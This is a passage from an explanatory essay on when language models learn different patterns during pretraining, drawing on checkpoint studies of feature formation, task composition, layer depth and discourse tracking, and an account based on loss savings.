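| Nouns made from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Detectors for particular word pieces gave way to detectors for whole grammatical classes, and this continued long after accuracy had levelled off. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* that most features begin to form around one point in training, and more complex ones emerge later. But the order isn't strict. The "woman" feature mattered early and late but not much in between. Prepositions aren't a complex pattern, and the model may have represented them long before they affected agreement. People also labelled the features by hand, and the measured effects are approximate.

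Simple patterns can also fade during training. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) trained probes on checkpoints of two models with about 7 billion parameters. Word identity was easier to read from the early checkpoints than from the finished models, while inflection (such as singular or plural) stayed easy to read throughout.

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn the parts of a task before the whole. They evaluated checkpoints of ten models on 91 small tasks, some of which combined others. For example, one task was to turn "run" into "running", and another also required putting it in capitals, as "RUNNING". Models learned copying and simple coreference first, then changes of case, changes of word form, translation, and finally the harder combinations. Tasks reached 80% accuracy in a similar order across models, with an average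 rank correlation of 0.81.

In 54 of 76 cases, models learned the combined task no earlier than either of its parts. This could happen without composition, because a model that gets each of two steps right 85% of the time will get both right only about 72% of the time. It would reach 80% on the combined task later even if learning one step did nothing to help it learn the other. The checkpoints were also about 20 billion tokens apart, too far to show what happened in the early period when Pythia-1B learned agreement. The models agreed much less on the order when Liu and colleagues measured each against its own best score instead of a fixed accuracy threshold.

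### Late patterns in early layers

Training adjusts every layer at every step, so when a model learns a pattern doesn't determine where in the network the pattern is stored. The word "helicopter" is much rarer than "the", and a model may need billions of tokens to learn a good vector for it, but that vector still enters the residual stream before the first layer. Word frequencies are among the first things a model learns, though it can store them in the last step of its computation.

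Bayazit and colleagues' features all come from one middle layer, so the change from word pieces to grammatical classes happened within that layer, without any movement up the network. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) measured how widely activations spread across the available directions and found the same three phases of training at every depth. In Zeiler and Fergus's image network, by contrast, the lower layers settled first. In one of the authorship models, the layer that mattered most shifted downward during training.

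The order in which skills appear during training can also conflict with their order across layers. Simple coreference was among the first skills that Liu and colleagues' models learned, ahead of changing a word's form, but it came last in the BERT pipeline. The tasks differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is a reason not to use one order as evidence for the other. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) analyse training time, layer and model size separately in *The Birth of Knowledge*. They found that concepts appear at clear thresholds of training time and model size, but found an unexpected "semantic reactivation" across the layers.

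### Beyond the sentence

There is much less evidence about discourse and style. The closest measurement is in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026), which followed OLMo-2-7B from 5 billion to 3.9 trillion training tokens. The model read facts about several people and then a question about one of them. It could represent the question by the person's name or by the order in which the text mentioned the people.

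At 5 billion tokens, the model seemed to be using names. It switched to order of mention early in training, before it could use that order to find the right fact, and the pattern across layers settled only late in training. In the ferry passage, a model could use order of mention to keep track of the mail and the doctor when they reappear in the second paragraph. This is only a small part of paragraph structure, and none of these checkpoint studies tracked how models learn contrasts, changes of topic or an author's voice.

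A test for patterns that appear early in training needs checkpoints from before they appear. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses Pythia checkpoints starting from the first step, but its earliest checkpoint for OLMo-2-7B is step 1,000. By then, OLMo-2-7B had trained on about 5 billion tokens, more than Pythia-1B needed to learn agreement.

When tested on Belrose and colleagues' random text, the largest Pythia model was already adjusting its predictions slightly to the kind of text it was given by step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Imitating a writer requires a similar adjustment, in which the model uses the habits in the text so far to predict the next word. The random text had no author, so this doesn't show that the model could follow a voice, but it does suggest that a simple version of the skill can develop before the model has finished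 learning grammar.

### The biggest savings first

Most of this order has a simpler explanation. Training reduces the loss, so a model may first learn the patterns that reduce it most, which tend to be common and need little context. Belrose and colleagues argue similarly that simple statistics account for most of the loss at the start, so training improves the model's fit to them until further gains are difficult.

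Some invented numbers illustrate how much the savings could differ. Suppose that knowing how common each word is saves 5 bits per token, or 5,000 bits over 1,000 tokens. Agreement across an interrupting clause might come up five times in those 1,000 tokens and save 1 bit each time, or 5 bits in total. The ferry writer's liking for "so" might save 2 bits over 1,000 tokens of that writer's work, but if that work makes up a millionth of the training data, the average saving is almost nothing. But a general ability to adapt to any writer's favourite words could save 2 bits per 1,000 tokens in everybody's work, which is not far below the saving from agreement. On this account, a model might learn to follow voices in general fairly early and learn a particular obscure writer's voice very late or never.

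Some exceptions to the usual order fit this explanation. In three of Liu and colleagues' cases, models learned the combined task before either of its parts. All three involved giving the first letter of a word, which is simple but seldom needed in ordinary text. A network that Karpathy trained on the Linux source code could reproduce a long software licence character by character, but it failed to use variable names consistently within a short function. The licence is longer, but it appears in the same form in many files.

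But how much a pattern reduces the loss doesn't fully explain when a model learns it, because some patterns don't reduce the loss until the model has learned others. For example, the later head in an induction circuit is useless without the earlier one. Chen and colleagues' BERT may be a larger example. When they suppressed syntactic attention, the model's grammar never suddenly improved, even though better grammar would still have reduced the loss.
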